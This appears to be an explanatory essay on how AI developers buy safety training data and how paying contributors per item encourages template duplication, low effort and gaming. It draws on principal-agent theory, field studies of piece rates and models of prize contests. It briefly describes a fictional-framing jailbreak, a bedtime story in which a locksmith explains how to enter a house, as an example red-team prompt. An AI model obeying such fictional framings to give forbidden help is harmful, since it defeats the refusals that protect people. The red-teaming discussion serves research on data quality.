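# Gaming and quality loss when safety training data is bought by the item

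## What safety data do developers buy, and how do they pay for it?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them in stages. The first stage uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Later stages use far smaller collections, many of them made by people who write examples or judge the model's answers. Some of this later material is meant to stop the model from doing harm, and developers get this safety data partly from their own staff and partly from outside. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists crowdworkers at data vendors, professional security firms and volunteers at public hacking events among the outside sources.

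According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that they produced about 133 million exchanges. That count covers all kinds of feedback, not only safety work.

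At that volume, the buyer (the organisation paying for data to train or test a model) can inspect few items closely. So it pays contributors, the people who write, find or judge the items, based on some simpler sign that the work is good.

### The data

A red-team prompt is an input written to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output, so that the developer can fix the weakness. A mild example is a request for a bedtime story in which a retired locksmith explains how he gets into a house without a key. A model that refuses the plain question may answer it as a story. The developer can then train the model on the prompt paired with the answer it should have given, or keep the prompt as a test for the next model. It can also use the prompt to train a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as reproduced by the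 policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, commits the company to updating its classifiers with data from red-teaming and its bug bounty programme.

Preference data records which of two or more model answers a person judged better or less harmful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take two vitamin tablets today after forgetting yesterday's. One answer is a flat yes, the other advises checking the label and carrying on as normal, and the contributor picks the second. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the procedure, developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer *y* to a prompt *x* a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual assumption is that

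P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)))

so that equal scores mean a coin toss and a gap of 2 means about 88 choices in 100. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices come out as likely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot itself to give answers that score highly, a method that goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contributor's click therefore reaches the chatbot at one remove.

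A rare-case example is an item showing a kind of failure that random sampling seldom finds. For instance, a cooking assistant might always warn about allergens except when a question switches from English to Korean mid-sentence. If this failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. A developer who has examples of the failure can add corrected versions to the training data and check later models for it.

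These categories overlap. A red-team prompt may expose a rare failure, and the person who wrote it may also judge the answer, as crowdworkers did for a dataset Anthropic published in 2022.

### From instruction to training set

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a comparison is made, from the prompt to the finished training set. The chip company NVIDIA released the dataset, which holds 40,476 comparisons. It is a general dataset, and the team removed unsafe prompts and answers, but a safety comparison would go through much the same steps.

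An item starts as a prompt from a public archive of real chatbot conversations. Two models from a pool of 17 each answer it. Three to five annotators then independently rate the pair on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and justify their rating in a sentence or two. They follow written guidelines on what to look for, and may search the web but not use language models. NVIDIA got its annotators, more than 6,400 in all, from two vendors. Scale AI supplied those for general, scientific and coding questions, and Translated supplied those for other languages.

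The next step is the check, a human or automatic test that decides whether an item counts. Wang and colleagues drop a pair if any annotator called both answers invalid. Otherwise they take the three judgments closest to one another and average them, unless those three differ by more than two points, in which case they drop the pair. They keep pairs that average to a tie in the public release but don't use them to train the reward model.

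The buyer wants to know which answer is better but can observe only whether three people agree. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, at 0.89 on a statistic where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues credit careful recruitment, quality control and the filter. Because the filter selects for agreement, it accounts for some of the 0.89, and three people who each picked the longer answer without reading would pass it. Results also differed by vendor. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train their people differently or that the prompts in the multilingual part were easier.

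For red-team prompts, the proxy starts to diverge from the goal earlier, in the instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some instructions amount to "make the AI behave badly", while others name a single risk area and divide it into subcategories. Some never define a harmful response. Time limits range from thirty minutes to two weeks, and incentives include fixed payment, prize money and appeals to help AI safety.

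Feffer and colleagues argue that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, so the organiser determines the range of risks it covers. They also ran 22,500 simulated attacks with language models as the attackers, varying only the instructions. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. Paid people might respond differently.

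Developers often buy data through a contract with a vendor instead of directly from contributors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes data typically arriving in several batches over six weeks, and gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract. The platform sets contributors' terms and may pay them as soon as an item passes review.

The buyer may filter again before training. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Meta as saying that, for its Llama 3 models, it pruned low-quality and low-difficulty pairs and removed items that duplicated the meaning of others. This filtering may not have covered the preference data. If the buyer filters after paying, the training set is cleaner but the contributor's earnings don't change.

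### Ways of paying

| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who bears the cost of a fruitless hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Time at work | The buyer |
| Piece rate | Each item submitted or accepted | The contributor |
| Bonus | A stated result, on top of hourly or piece pay | Depends on the base pay |
| Bounty | An item that meets a stated target, such as causing a model error | The contributor |
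| Contest | A place among the prize winners | The contributor, who may also go unpaid for good work |

Hourly pay is fairly common in safety work. *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety*, a job advertisement from the Canadian developer Cohere, offers contractors in the United States $40 an hour, including $10 in hazard pay, to label and rank text that may be violent or sexual. OpenTrain AI's *AI Safety Red Teamer* advertises $70 to $84 an hour for writing adversarial prompts.

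Mindrift, a platform for freelance AI trainers, pays a piece rate. A contributor accepts a task at a stated price and receives that amount only if the work passes a quality check, however long it took. In the company's example, two people work on a project priced at $30 an hour. One finishes ten tasks in an hour and the other finishes three, so the faster one earns more than three times as much if everything passes. Some projects allow a second attempt at rejected work.

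Projects on Alignerr, a similar platform, can pay by the hour, by the task, or by the number of turns in a conversation. Under one arrangement, a task earns nothing until it has completed the review cycle and been marked "Accepted". Some projects on Outlier add bonuses for specific outcomes. Anthropic's bug bounty is a bounty in the strict sense, and several of the researchers' red-teaming competitions are contests, whose unusual incentives need separate treatment. The platforms' terms cover AI training work in general, so they show which payment schemes exist but not how much safety data developers buy through each.

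A buyer may pay by the item rather than by the hour partly because items are easy to count and hours are hard to verify remotely. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter about online gig work, describes a contractor who lost six hours' pay on a completed project because the tracking software's screenshots showed too little keyboard activity, although the task was mostly reading. Careful preference judging is also mostly reading, so this kind of monitoring will tend to penalise the most careful workers.

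The other reason to offer a bounty is that nobody knows in advance who will find a new way past a model's defences, and a strong CV may be a poor predictor. A bounty lets many people try, and the buyer pays only for what they find. Alignerr always pays its reviewers by the hour, even on projects where everyone else is paid by the task. The company gives no reason, but the rule makes sense because a reviewer paid by the task could earn the most by approving everything at a glance.

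### What the buyer wants from a dataset

A count of accepted items leaves out most of what makes a dataset useful. An item is valid if it is what it is claimed to be, such as a prompt that does draw harmful output or a preferred answer that is better than the alternative. It is difficult if a capable current model still gets it wrong, or if the two answers are close enough that choosing between them takes care. It is distinct if it adds information that earlier items lack, which a reworded near-duplicate barely does. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of failure that the dataset as a whole contains.

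A buyer might receive 1,000 red-team prompts, of which 950 work even against the newest model. Validity is then 95 per cent, and difficulty is high. But 900 of the working prompts are the locksmith story with the trade and the grandchild changed, and the whole collection falls under three of the twenty kinds of harm on the buyer's list, so coverage is 15 per cent. A buyer who pays for each working prompt pays for 950 and gets only about fifty distinct ones.

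In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners about how they build and judge such datasets. Twelve had created their own data and ten had reused other people's. The researchers found them through public repositories, and fifteen were PhD students while only three came from industry, so the interviews are a better guide to public research data than to purchasing at the large developers.

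Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and they cared about attack success rate (the share of prompts that get the forbidden output), coverage and diversity. Four of them warned that a set can seem to cover a lot while many of its prompts differ by only a few words. One had found this in BeaverTails, a widely used public dataset that lists more than 100 harmful actions, where most of the sentences reworked the same action. Another made a similar complaint about AdvBench, a second standard set.

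Measuring coverage also requires a list of the failures that matter, and practitioners who reused data mostly adopted an existing one. One practitioner considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category of a published taxonomy. A dataset can meet that standard and still lack examples of harms that the taxonomy omits.

The practitioners had trouble even deciding whether an attack was valid. A model asked about bomb-making may reply with harmless, fictional instructions, and they had no settled view on whether that counts as a successful attack. Some prompts worked on one run and failed on the next. Two interviewees could not decide whether reproducing a pop song's lyrics was a violation.

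Practitioners still turn to automatic judges because of the volume of data. One had run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, far too many for people to read. Another found that an automatic judge could give the same prompt different scores at different times. Only eight reported any human evaluation, and most practitioners gave no particular criterion for choosing evaluators. If payment depends on checks like these, a prompt that draws harmless nonsense can earn as much as one that exposes a real danger.

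### Low effort, duplication and gaming

People in the field tend to conflate the different causes of poor items. A contributor with too little time, skill or interest may do bad work without trying to exploit the check. This is honest low effort, and the platform can cause it. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that data labellers in Venezuela and Colombia worked under strict timers, and that the task went back into the pool when the time ran out.

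Items can be near-duplicates whatever their writers intended. Two people can think of the locksmith story independently, and instructions that include a worked example may lead many writers to imitate it. The practitioner who complained about BeaverTails did not allege bad faith.

Gaming means raising one's pay by passing the check without supplying what the buyer wants. For example, someone might learn that the locksmith story passes and send it in forty more times with a plumber, a glazier and so on, knowing that the buyer wants new weaknesses. This is gaming even if the instructions never mentioned repetition, though the buyer is then partly to blame.

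It can be impossible to tell from the data alone which of these has happened. One of the 22 practitioners worried that anonymous annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, might work carelessly to earn money quickly. An annotator there who always picks the longer answer may be tired, may sincerely like long answers, or may have worked out that other annotators favour them and that annotators are paid for agreeing. More time and clearer guidelines would help the tired annotator but would not change what the strategic one does, because that annotator already understands the task.

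## What does paying per item do to effort and quality?

An annotator who picks the longer answer because agreement pays is exploiting a gap between what the buyer wants and what the buyer can see. Economists study such gaps as principal-agent problems, in which an agent (here, the contributor) works for a principal (the buyer) and only the agent knows how much care went into the work. Contributors have no financial reason to try hard if they earn the same whatever they submit, but paying by the item gives them a reason to work hard at producing items that count toward their pay.

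Early theory mostly treated effort as a single thing, and the main obstacle to paying by results was luck. A contributor might write a good prompt and earn nothing for it because the model happens to refuse it that day. Most people dislike an income that depends on luck, so the buyer has to pay more on average to compensate. By that reasoning, payment by results should be common wherever results are easy to count, yet many jobs with countable output pay a fixed wage. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that this is because most jobs consist of several tasks, some of which nobody can measure well.

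The dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores is one example. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Even a hardworking, honest teacher can respond this way, because an extra hour of drill leaves an hour less for other teaching. A few teachers may cheat to raise the scores. In 1989 a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

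### The multitask model

Suppose a contributor divides effort between volume, *t*₁, and novelty, *t*₂. The effort imposes a burden of time and tedium, *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), which grows faster the more they do. The buyer gains *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) but observes only a count of accepted items, *x*, which equals *t*₁ plus random error. The buyer therefore pays *β* + *αx*, where *β* is a fixed sum and *α* is the piece rate.

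The contributor puts effort into volume, *t*₁, until the extra cost of a little more equals the extra pay, or *C*₁ = *α*. Novelty earns nothing, so the contributor puts effort into it only until more would be a burden. That effort need not be zero, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit and need payment only to go beyond it.

Now the buyer raises *α*. Effort on volume goes up. If volume and novelty compete for the same hours and attention, each bit of novelty now costs the contributor more than before, and effort on novelty goes down. An extra unit of *t*₁ displaces *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of *t*₂, where *C*₁₂ measures how much volume work adds to the cost of novelty and *C*₂₂ measures how quickly novelty becomes tiring by itself. A buyer who allows for this should set the piece rate at

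*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the buyer of a little more volume and a little more novelty, *r* is the contributor's dislike of risk, and *σ*² is how much luck affects the count. The denominator accounts for luck, which lowers the best rate. The numerator is the value of the extra volume minus the value of the novelty it displaces.

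Suppose luck is negligible, a unit of volume is worth $2, a unit of novelty is worth $3, and each unit of volume displaces half a unit of novelty. The best piece rate is then $2 minus $1.50, or 50 cents. If a unit of novelty is worth $4, the best rate is zero, and above $4 the buyer would do better to charge people for submitting. Counting volume more accurately doesn't help, because the problem is that the buyer isn't counting novelty.

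The rate the buyer should pay depends heavily on the sign of *C*₁₂. If writing many prompts makes new ideas come more easily, *C*₁₂ is negative and the rate should be higher than the value of volume alone would justify. Some red-teamers may work like this while they are learning, but that is harder to believe of someone forty hours into a project.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out an extreme case, in which the contributor cares only about total hours worked and can move them freely between tasks. If the buyer pays for volume but not for novelty, the contributor spends every hour on volume. If the output is also worthless without novelty, which isn't measured, a fixed wage beats any piece rate, even for a contributor who doesn't mind risk. On a fixed wage, the contributor willingly works up to a limit and doesn't mind how the time is divided, so the buyer can ask for the best division.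 With a positive piece rate, novelty gets no time and the output is worth nothing.

The result depends on that willing effort. A staff member who cares about the product may supply plenty, but an anonymous contributor choosing among dozens of listed tasks may supply almost none, and a fixed wage then buys very little work of any kind. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly contrast a freelance writer, whom a publication might pay by the word, with a salaried staff reporter. They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. Alignerr's hourly pay for reviewers follows the same logic.

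### Fresh prompts against template variations

Paying per item can strongly tempt red-teamers to submit variations of one prompt instead of writing new ones. In an invented example, a buyer pays $1.50 for every red-team prompt that passes an automatic check. A new prompt takes six minutes to think up and write. If a contributor already has a prompt that works, such as the locksmith's bedtime story, they can produce a variation in a minute by changing the trade and the grandchild.

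| | Fresh prompts | Template variations |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per prompt | 6 | 1 |
| Share that pass | 90% | 60% |
| Submitted per hour | 10 | 60 |
| Accepted per hour | 9 | 36 |
| Earnings per hour | $13.50 | $54 |

Variations still pay four times as well as fresh prompts, even though the check rejects them four times as often. To remove that advantage, the buyer would need a check that rejects at least 85 per cent of variations, letting through no more than nine an hour. At 85 per cent, the two would pay the same, so the contributor would still have no reason to prefer fresh prompts.

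Paying more per item doesn't help, because variations pay better at any price if their pass rate per minute is higher. Here it is 60 per cent against 15 per cent. If the buyer doubles the price, variations earn $108 against $27.

A stricter check helps only if it targets variations rather than fresh prompts. Suppose the buyer tightens the rules and only 60 per cent of fresh prompts now pass. An hour spent writing fresh prompts then earns $9, and the check would have to reject 90 per cent of variations to bring their hourly earnings down to the same level.

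In this example, the contributor loses only the minute spent on each rejected item. If each rejection also carried a penalty of about $1.76, the contributor would earn a little under $12 an hour with either strategy. Some platforms penalize rejections through reputation. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, which buyers can use to screen applicants.

The buyer may not notice any of this in the accounts, because an accepted item costs $1.50 either way. Real collections do contain templates, but nobody can tell from the arithmetic how many people would choose to write them. Some contributors would find this dull or dishonest, and others would worry about losing access to the platform. Most of the evidence on how strongly people respond to such incentives comes from outside AI.

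### Piece rates in the workplace

The best-known case is Safelite, an American company that fits replacement car windows. It moved from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent and that profits also rose. In a 1996 working paper on the same change, he had estimated the effect at 20 to 36 per cent of output, depending on what he held constant. Each worker received about half of their own productivity gain in higher wages.

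Part of the increase came from a change in who worked there. *Safelight Autoglass*, a set of MIT Sloan teaching slides, rounds the total to 40 per cent and attributes half to the same workers producing more and half to better workers joining. Piece rates attract people who do well under them, which at Safelite meant people who could fit windscreens quickly. On a red-teaming project with a weak check, they would attract people who are quick with templates, while a careful writer earning $13.50 an hour might well leave.

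Safelite was also an easy case because faulty windscreens came back and fitters had to redo them at their own cost. In effect, the company charged them for poor quality. With safety training data, nobody sends back a repetitive item, such as the thirty-seventh example about a locksmith.

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a harder case, in which researchers could see quality that managers could not. The experiment involved 126 workers at five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian, who packed alarm devices, wedged parts into clock modules and did similar light work. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they checked at most 5 per cent of the goods for defects and did not trace defects to individual workers. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined everything, hour by hour, often after the workers had gone home.

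Each session had three rounds, each lasting about a day. After a baseline round, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped for the third round. The bonus was around 40 per cent of base pay.

Compared with the baseline, hourly output rose by 25.6 per cent with the bonus and by 9.4 per cent with the encouraging letter, but quality fell. Workers made 0.9 per cent of possible errors in the baseline round, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. After adjusting for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 per cent relative to the letter. That estimate looks much larger than the gap between the raw averages, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.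 About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so the team added a tiny constant before calculating proportional changes. They report that the size of the constant made no difference.

The factories still benefited, since output rose even after subtracting the defects. Whether a data buyer would benefit depends on how much harm a bad item does. A badly packed clock is only one lost clock, but a wrong preference label can skew the reward model trained on it.

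The trade-off appeared only among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29 per cent relative to the letter, and their defect rate rose by 97 per cent. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7 per cent more, with no detectable change in defects. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), the published version, draws the same distinction. The researchers suspect that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. If so, a buyer should expect quality to fall much more when switching from hourly pay to payment by the item than when adding a bonus to an existing piece rate. However, the two groups worked in different factories on different products, so pay may not be the only reason their results differed.

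Other field studies found better results with piece rates. In their review, Hong and colleagues note that Tanjim Hossain and John List (2012) ran a similar bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and saw no loss of quality. Omar Al-Ubaydli and colleagues (2012) got better work from people on a piece rate than from people on a flat wage. Some of these studies used temporary workers, who may have hoped to be hired again. It seems to matter a good deal whether people think somebody may look at their work. If they do, they don't necessarily neglect the parts that earn nothing.

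### Pay and bonuses in online work

Online tasks are closer to data work because they are short, remote and done for a stranger. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009) paid people on Mechanical Turk to put traffic-camera pictures back in order. Watts said in a talk, reported in the Pennsylvania Gazette, that the pictures were taken two seconds apart, which makes them hard to sort when traffic is slow. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three pay levels, from 1 to 10 cents a set. People who were paid more sorted more sets, but no more accurately.

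Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a price by the first figure one sees. When they asked workers what a fair payment would have been, those paid 1 cent said 5 cents on average, and those paid 10 cents said 13. Almost everyone felt slightly underpaid, whatever they had earned, so higher pay did not make them more careful. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, offer a simpler explanation: a worker paid a fixed sum per completed task does best to submit barely acceptable work and start on the next task.

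In a second experiment, Mason and Watts used word puzzles to compare paying for each word found with a quota, which paid only for completed puzzles. Workers under the quota did better work for less money. Unlike a puzzle, though, a list of the ways a chatbot can go wrong has no definite end.

Later studies of pay levels have had mixed results. In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers a standard IQ questionnaire and found that performance did not rise steadily with pay. In an experiment on analysing information during disasters, described by the British innovation foundation Nesta, higher pay made labels less accurate. The experimenters had trouble recruiting enough people and had to change their plan partway through, so this result deserves less weight.

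If paying more per item doesn't reliably make workers more careful, a buyer can make part of the pay depend on quality. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen (2011) compared fourteen ways of motivating online raters, four of which tied a bonus or penalty to performance. These four either promised a reward for good work or threatened a punishment for bad work, and judged work either by whether it was right or by whether it agreed with other raters. Of the four, only the threat to punish disagreement measurably changed performance. Yin and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, say that two schemes improved quality and that both linked a worker's pay to other workers' answers.

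That is encouraging for preference data, where buyers often rely on agreement between annotators, but it may not transfer. When a question has a right answer that most people can find, trying to agree with others is much the same as trying to be right. But annotators comparing two chatbot answers can also agree by judging length instead of quality.

The bonus in that experiment was only 3 cents on top of 30. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, suspected that this explained the weak results and ran a series of larger experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the main one, 1,000 people proofread an article containing 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had inserted. Everyone could earn a base payment of 50 cents. Some could also earn $1 for finding at least 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found, some received the extra $1 however many they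 found, and some were not told about any bonus.

People with the conditional bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people with no bonus. So did people who received the dollar regardless, which at first sight contradicts Mason and Watts. The conditional bonus was cheaper, at 97 cents a person compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one.

Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar worked because few people on Mechanical Turk regard any payment as unconditional. A buyer can reject the work, and workers don't know exactly how good it has to be. To test this, they told half of the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base payment. Among workers with no bonus, those given this assurance found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. In a follow-up, workers who needed to find "5 typos" for the bonus found 1.9 fewer than workers who needed to find 25 per cent of what others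 found, although 25 per cent of 20 is also five.

Their explanation fits into one line. A worker chooses the quality *q* that gives the highest value of

*U*(*q*) = *p* · P(base | *q*) + *b* · P(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

where *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus, *c*(*q*) is the cost of working that well, and the probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Extra care pays only if the worker believes it will noticeably improve the chance of payment. Take an invented preference task that pays 50 cents, with no bonus. A careful judgement passes review 95 per cent of the time and a quick glance passes 80 per cent of the time. Care is then worth 7.5 cents, and if it takes three more minutes, the worker is being careful for $1.50 an hour.

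A bonus of 5 cents had no visible effect, but across the range the researchers tried, people found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar offered. Setting the standard at 25 or 75 per cent gave similar improvements, although the evidence for 25 per cent was weaker. Setting it at 100 per cent gave no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

Yin and colleagues had already found that the size of a bonus made no difference to performance. They offered workers 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on top of a base of 1 cent, for clicking a button quickly or for spotting five differences between two pictures. Their result is compatible with that of Ho and colleagues, because every worker was offered a bonus and even the smallest was four times the base. Changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. Each worker did two tasks in a row, and when the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4, the number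 of differences workers spotted fell by about 0.75 relative to those who stayed at 32. A buyer who cuts the rate partway through a project may therefore get worse work than one who paid the low rate from the start.

Ho and colleagues went on to try bonuses on three other tasks.

| Task | Standard for the $1 bonus | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 75% of the mistakes others found | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes a minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
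| Comparing 20 pairs of images | 80% of pairs right | Yes, by 0.17 pairs a minute | More pairs right |
| Copying out handwriting | 90% of words right | No clear relation | None overall |
| Transcribing accented speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of words right | No clear relation | None at any standard |

They call a task effort-responsive if a worker can do it better by trying harder, and they argue that bonuses help only on such tasks. The handwriting task was easy, and people without a bonus already got 95 per cent of the words right. The speech task was hard, and people without a bonus got 75 per cent, but offering a dollar didn't help people make out words they couldn't otherwise understand. Four tasks are few for a general rule, and people who take longer may differ in other ways. But the rule agrees with earlier laboratory research and helps explain why the online studies disagree.

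### From known answers to open-ended writing

Paying per prompt should lead writers to produce more prompts. People fitting windscreens, packing alarms and sorting pictures all produced more when higher output earned them more, and there is no obvious reason for writers to be different.

The improvements in quality are less certain to carry over, because they come from tasks with known answers. Ho and colleagues knew where the spelling mistakes were because they had inserted them. A buyer of preference data can do something similar by mixing in golden questions, whose answers the buyer already knows. A buyer of red-team prompts usually can't, because the prompts are meant to find weaknesses the buyer doesn't know about.

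Checking work against a known answer also rules out shortcuts. People could earn the proofreading bonus only by finding mistakes, so the experiment could show whether they would try harder but not whether they would look for a way around the work. A template becomes useful once a contributor has seen what passes and can submit it again. Participants had little chance to learn one, because Ho and colleagues barred people from repeating the same type of task, and Yin and colleagues allowed each person only one pair.

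Siddharth Suri and colleagues (2011) tested something closer to gaming. Workers rolled a die at home and earned 25 cents for each point they reported, and nobody could check the rolls. Honest reports would average 3.5. The 175 participants averaged 3.91, which would fit with about a third of those who rolled a one or a two claiming a higher number. Another 232 people reported thirty rolls each, so that a run of sixes would look suspicious. They averaged 3.57, and only one person claimed thirty sixes. Each point was worth only a cent in that version, which may also have reduced the temptation to lie. Most people evidently accepted less money rather than lie. But a contributor who submits a template isn't lying, so reluctance to lie may do less to prevent this.

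The evidence on open-ended writing is thin, but Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor (2014) tested payment for speed on referees, the academics who assess papers for a journal. According to Hong and colleagues, referees for the *Journal of Public Economics* who earned money for meeting a deadline sent in their reports sooner. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not, became slightly shorter. Holmstrom and Milgrom would lead one to expect this pattern, though the change was small and the referees were professionals with reputations to protect. Length is also only a rough measure of how useful a report is to an author.

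It is still unclear whether more effort improves red-team writing. An extra half-hour of thought may produce a new kind of attack, or the writer may not know enough about the subject for the time to help, like the listeners who couldn't make out the accents. Ho and colleagues suggest that a buyer find out by running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting quality against time spent, but for red-team prompts the wrong quality measure could spoil the test. In the invented example, prompts that took six minutes passed the check more often than prompts that took one, so a buyer who measured quality by pass rate would conclude that effort improves quality and that paying for each pass should work. The buyer would need someone who had read the earlier submissions to judge novelty separately in order to learn that the one-minute prompts all told the same story.

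## What happens when contributors compete for prizes?

A buyer who can't define novelty well enough to pay for it by the item may still recognise the best prompt among the entries. In a contest, the organiser ranks the entries and pays only for the top few, so a contributor gains little by submitting thirty-seven versions of the locksmith story. The drawback is that most of the work goes unpaid.

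### How much effort a prize buys

The simplest model has *n* identical entrants and one prize worth *V*. Each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, so an entrant who does half the work wins half the time. Effort is measured in dollars, as the amount the entrant could have earned elsewhere in that time.

An entrant who spends *x* while the others spend *y* between them expects a profit of

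*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

One more dollar of effort adds *V* · *y*/(*x* + *y*)² to expected winnings, and the entrant keeps working until that falls to one dollar. Since everybody is alike, *y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and each entrant spends

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

For a $10,000 prize, this gives:

| Entrants | Effort from each | Total effort | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
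| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $100 |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | $1 |

A hundred entrants do more work in total than two, but each does far less. If an hour is worth $50, each of two entrants works for fifty hours, while each of a hundred works for about two. Two hours is enough to try the obvious attacks on a chatbot and not much else. A buyer who wants one ingenious attack may therefore prefer two entrants, while a buyer who wants plenty of ordinary prompts should prefer a hundred. Organisers do differ in what they want. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) mention sales managers, who may run a contest to raise total sales.

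With a hundred entrants, each expects to make a dollar, so anyone who slightly overrates their chances is working at a loss. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reviews laboratory experiments on a version of the contest in which the highest effort always wins. In most of them, players spent more than the theory predicts in early rounds and cut back as they gained experience. A one-off competition may therefore attract more effort than the same competition run every month.

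How much people spend also depends on how reliably the judging rewards effort. The formula that Liu and colleagues use raises each entrant's output to a power *r* before working out the shares. The table assumes *r* is 1. If *r* is 1.5, each of two entrants spends $3,750 instead of $2,500, because a small lead counts for more. Luck in the judging has the opposite effect. Some practitioners interviewed about red-teaming data had found that a prompt could work on one run and fail on the next. When that happens, entrants have less reason to keep improving it.

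### Unequal skill and several prizes

If one of two entrants gets twice as much done per dollar as the other, each spends $2,222 instead of $2,500 in the same model, and the stronger one wins two times in three. If the gap is fourfold, each spends $1,600 and the stronger one wins four times in five. Both spend less because the weaker entrant is less likely to win and the stronger one can win with less effort.

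An organiser might respond by adding a second prize. The statistician Francis Galton asked in 1902 how best to divide £100 between first and second place, and suggested a ratio of three to one without saying what the organiser was trying to achieve. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) answers his question for an organiser who wants to maximise total effort. In its model, whoever makes the most effort always wins, and contestants know their own ability but only the general spread of other people's.

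A larger first prize makes all contestants work harder, especially the most able. Moving money from the first prize to a second prize makes the most able work less, because they now lose less money if they miss first place. Contestants of low ability work harder because they are more likely to come second than first.

The best way to divide the prize money depends on whether each extra hour of work is harder than the last. If it isn't, Moldovanu and Sela show that the organiser should put all the money into a single prize. If it is, several prizes may be better, because people at the top are already working at a pace that is hard to increase. In a 2000 draft of their paper, they work through an example with three contestants in which doubling effort makes it four times as burdensome. The best division there is about 63 per cent for first place and 37 per cent for second. Charging an entry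 fee to keep out weak contestants would only reduce total effort in this example.

Writing attacks for hours is tiring, so a red-teaming contest should probably have several prizes. But in the model, effort is equally useful wherever people direct it, while in a real contest a hundred people could work hard and all look for the same weaknesses.

### Why searchers crowd onto easy finds

Suppose ten people are looking for failures in a chatbot, and each has time to look for only one. Anyone who looks for failure A will find it. Failure B is harder, and each person who looks for it has a 25 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The buyer offers $1,000 for each failure, split equally among everyone who finds it.

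If *a* people look for A, each earns 1,000/*a* dollars. If *b* people look for B, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75^*b*. They are all equally likely to be among the finders, so each can expect

1,000 · (1 − 0.75^*b*)/*b* dollars.

| People on A | People on B | Pay for each on A | Expected pay for each on B | Chance that someone finds B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | $143 | $193 | 58% |
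| 6 | 4 | $167 | $171 | 68% |
| 5 | 5 | $200 | $153 | 76% |
| 1 | 9 | $1,000 | $103 | 92% |

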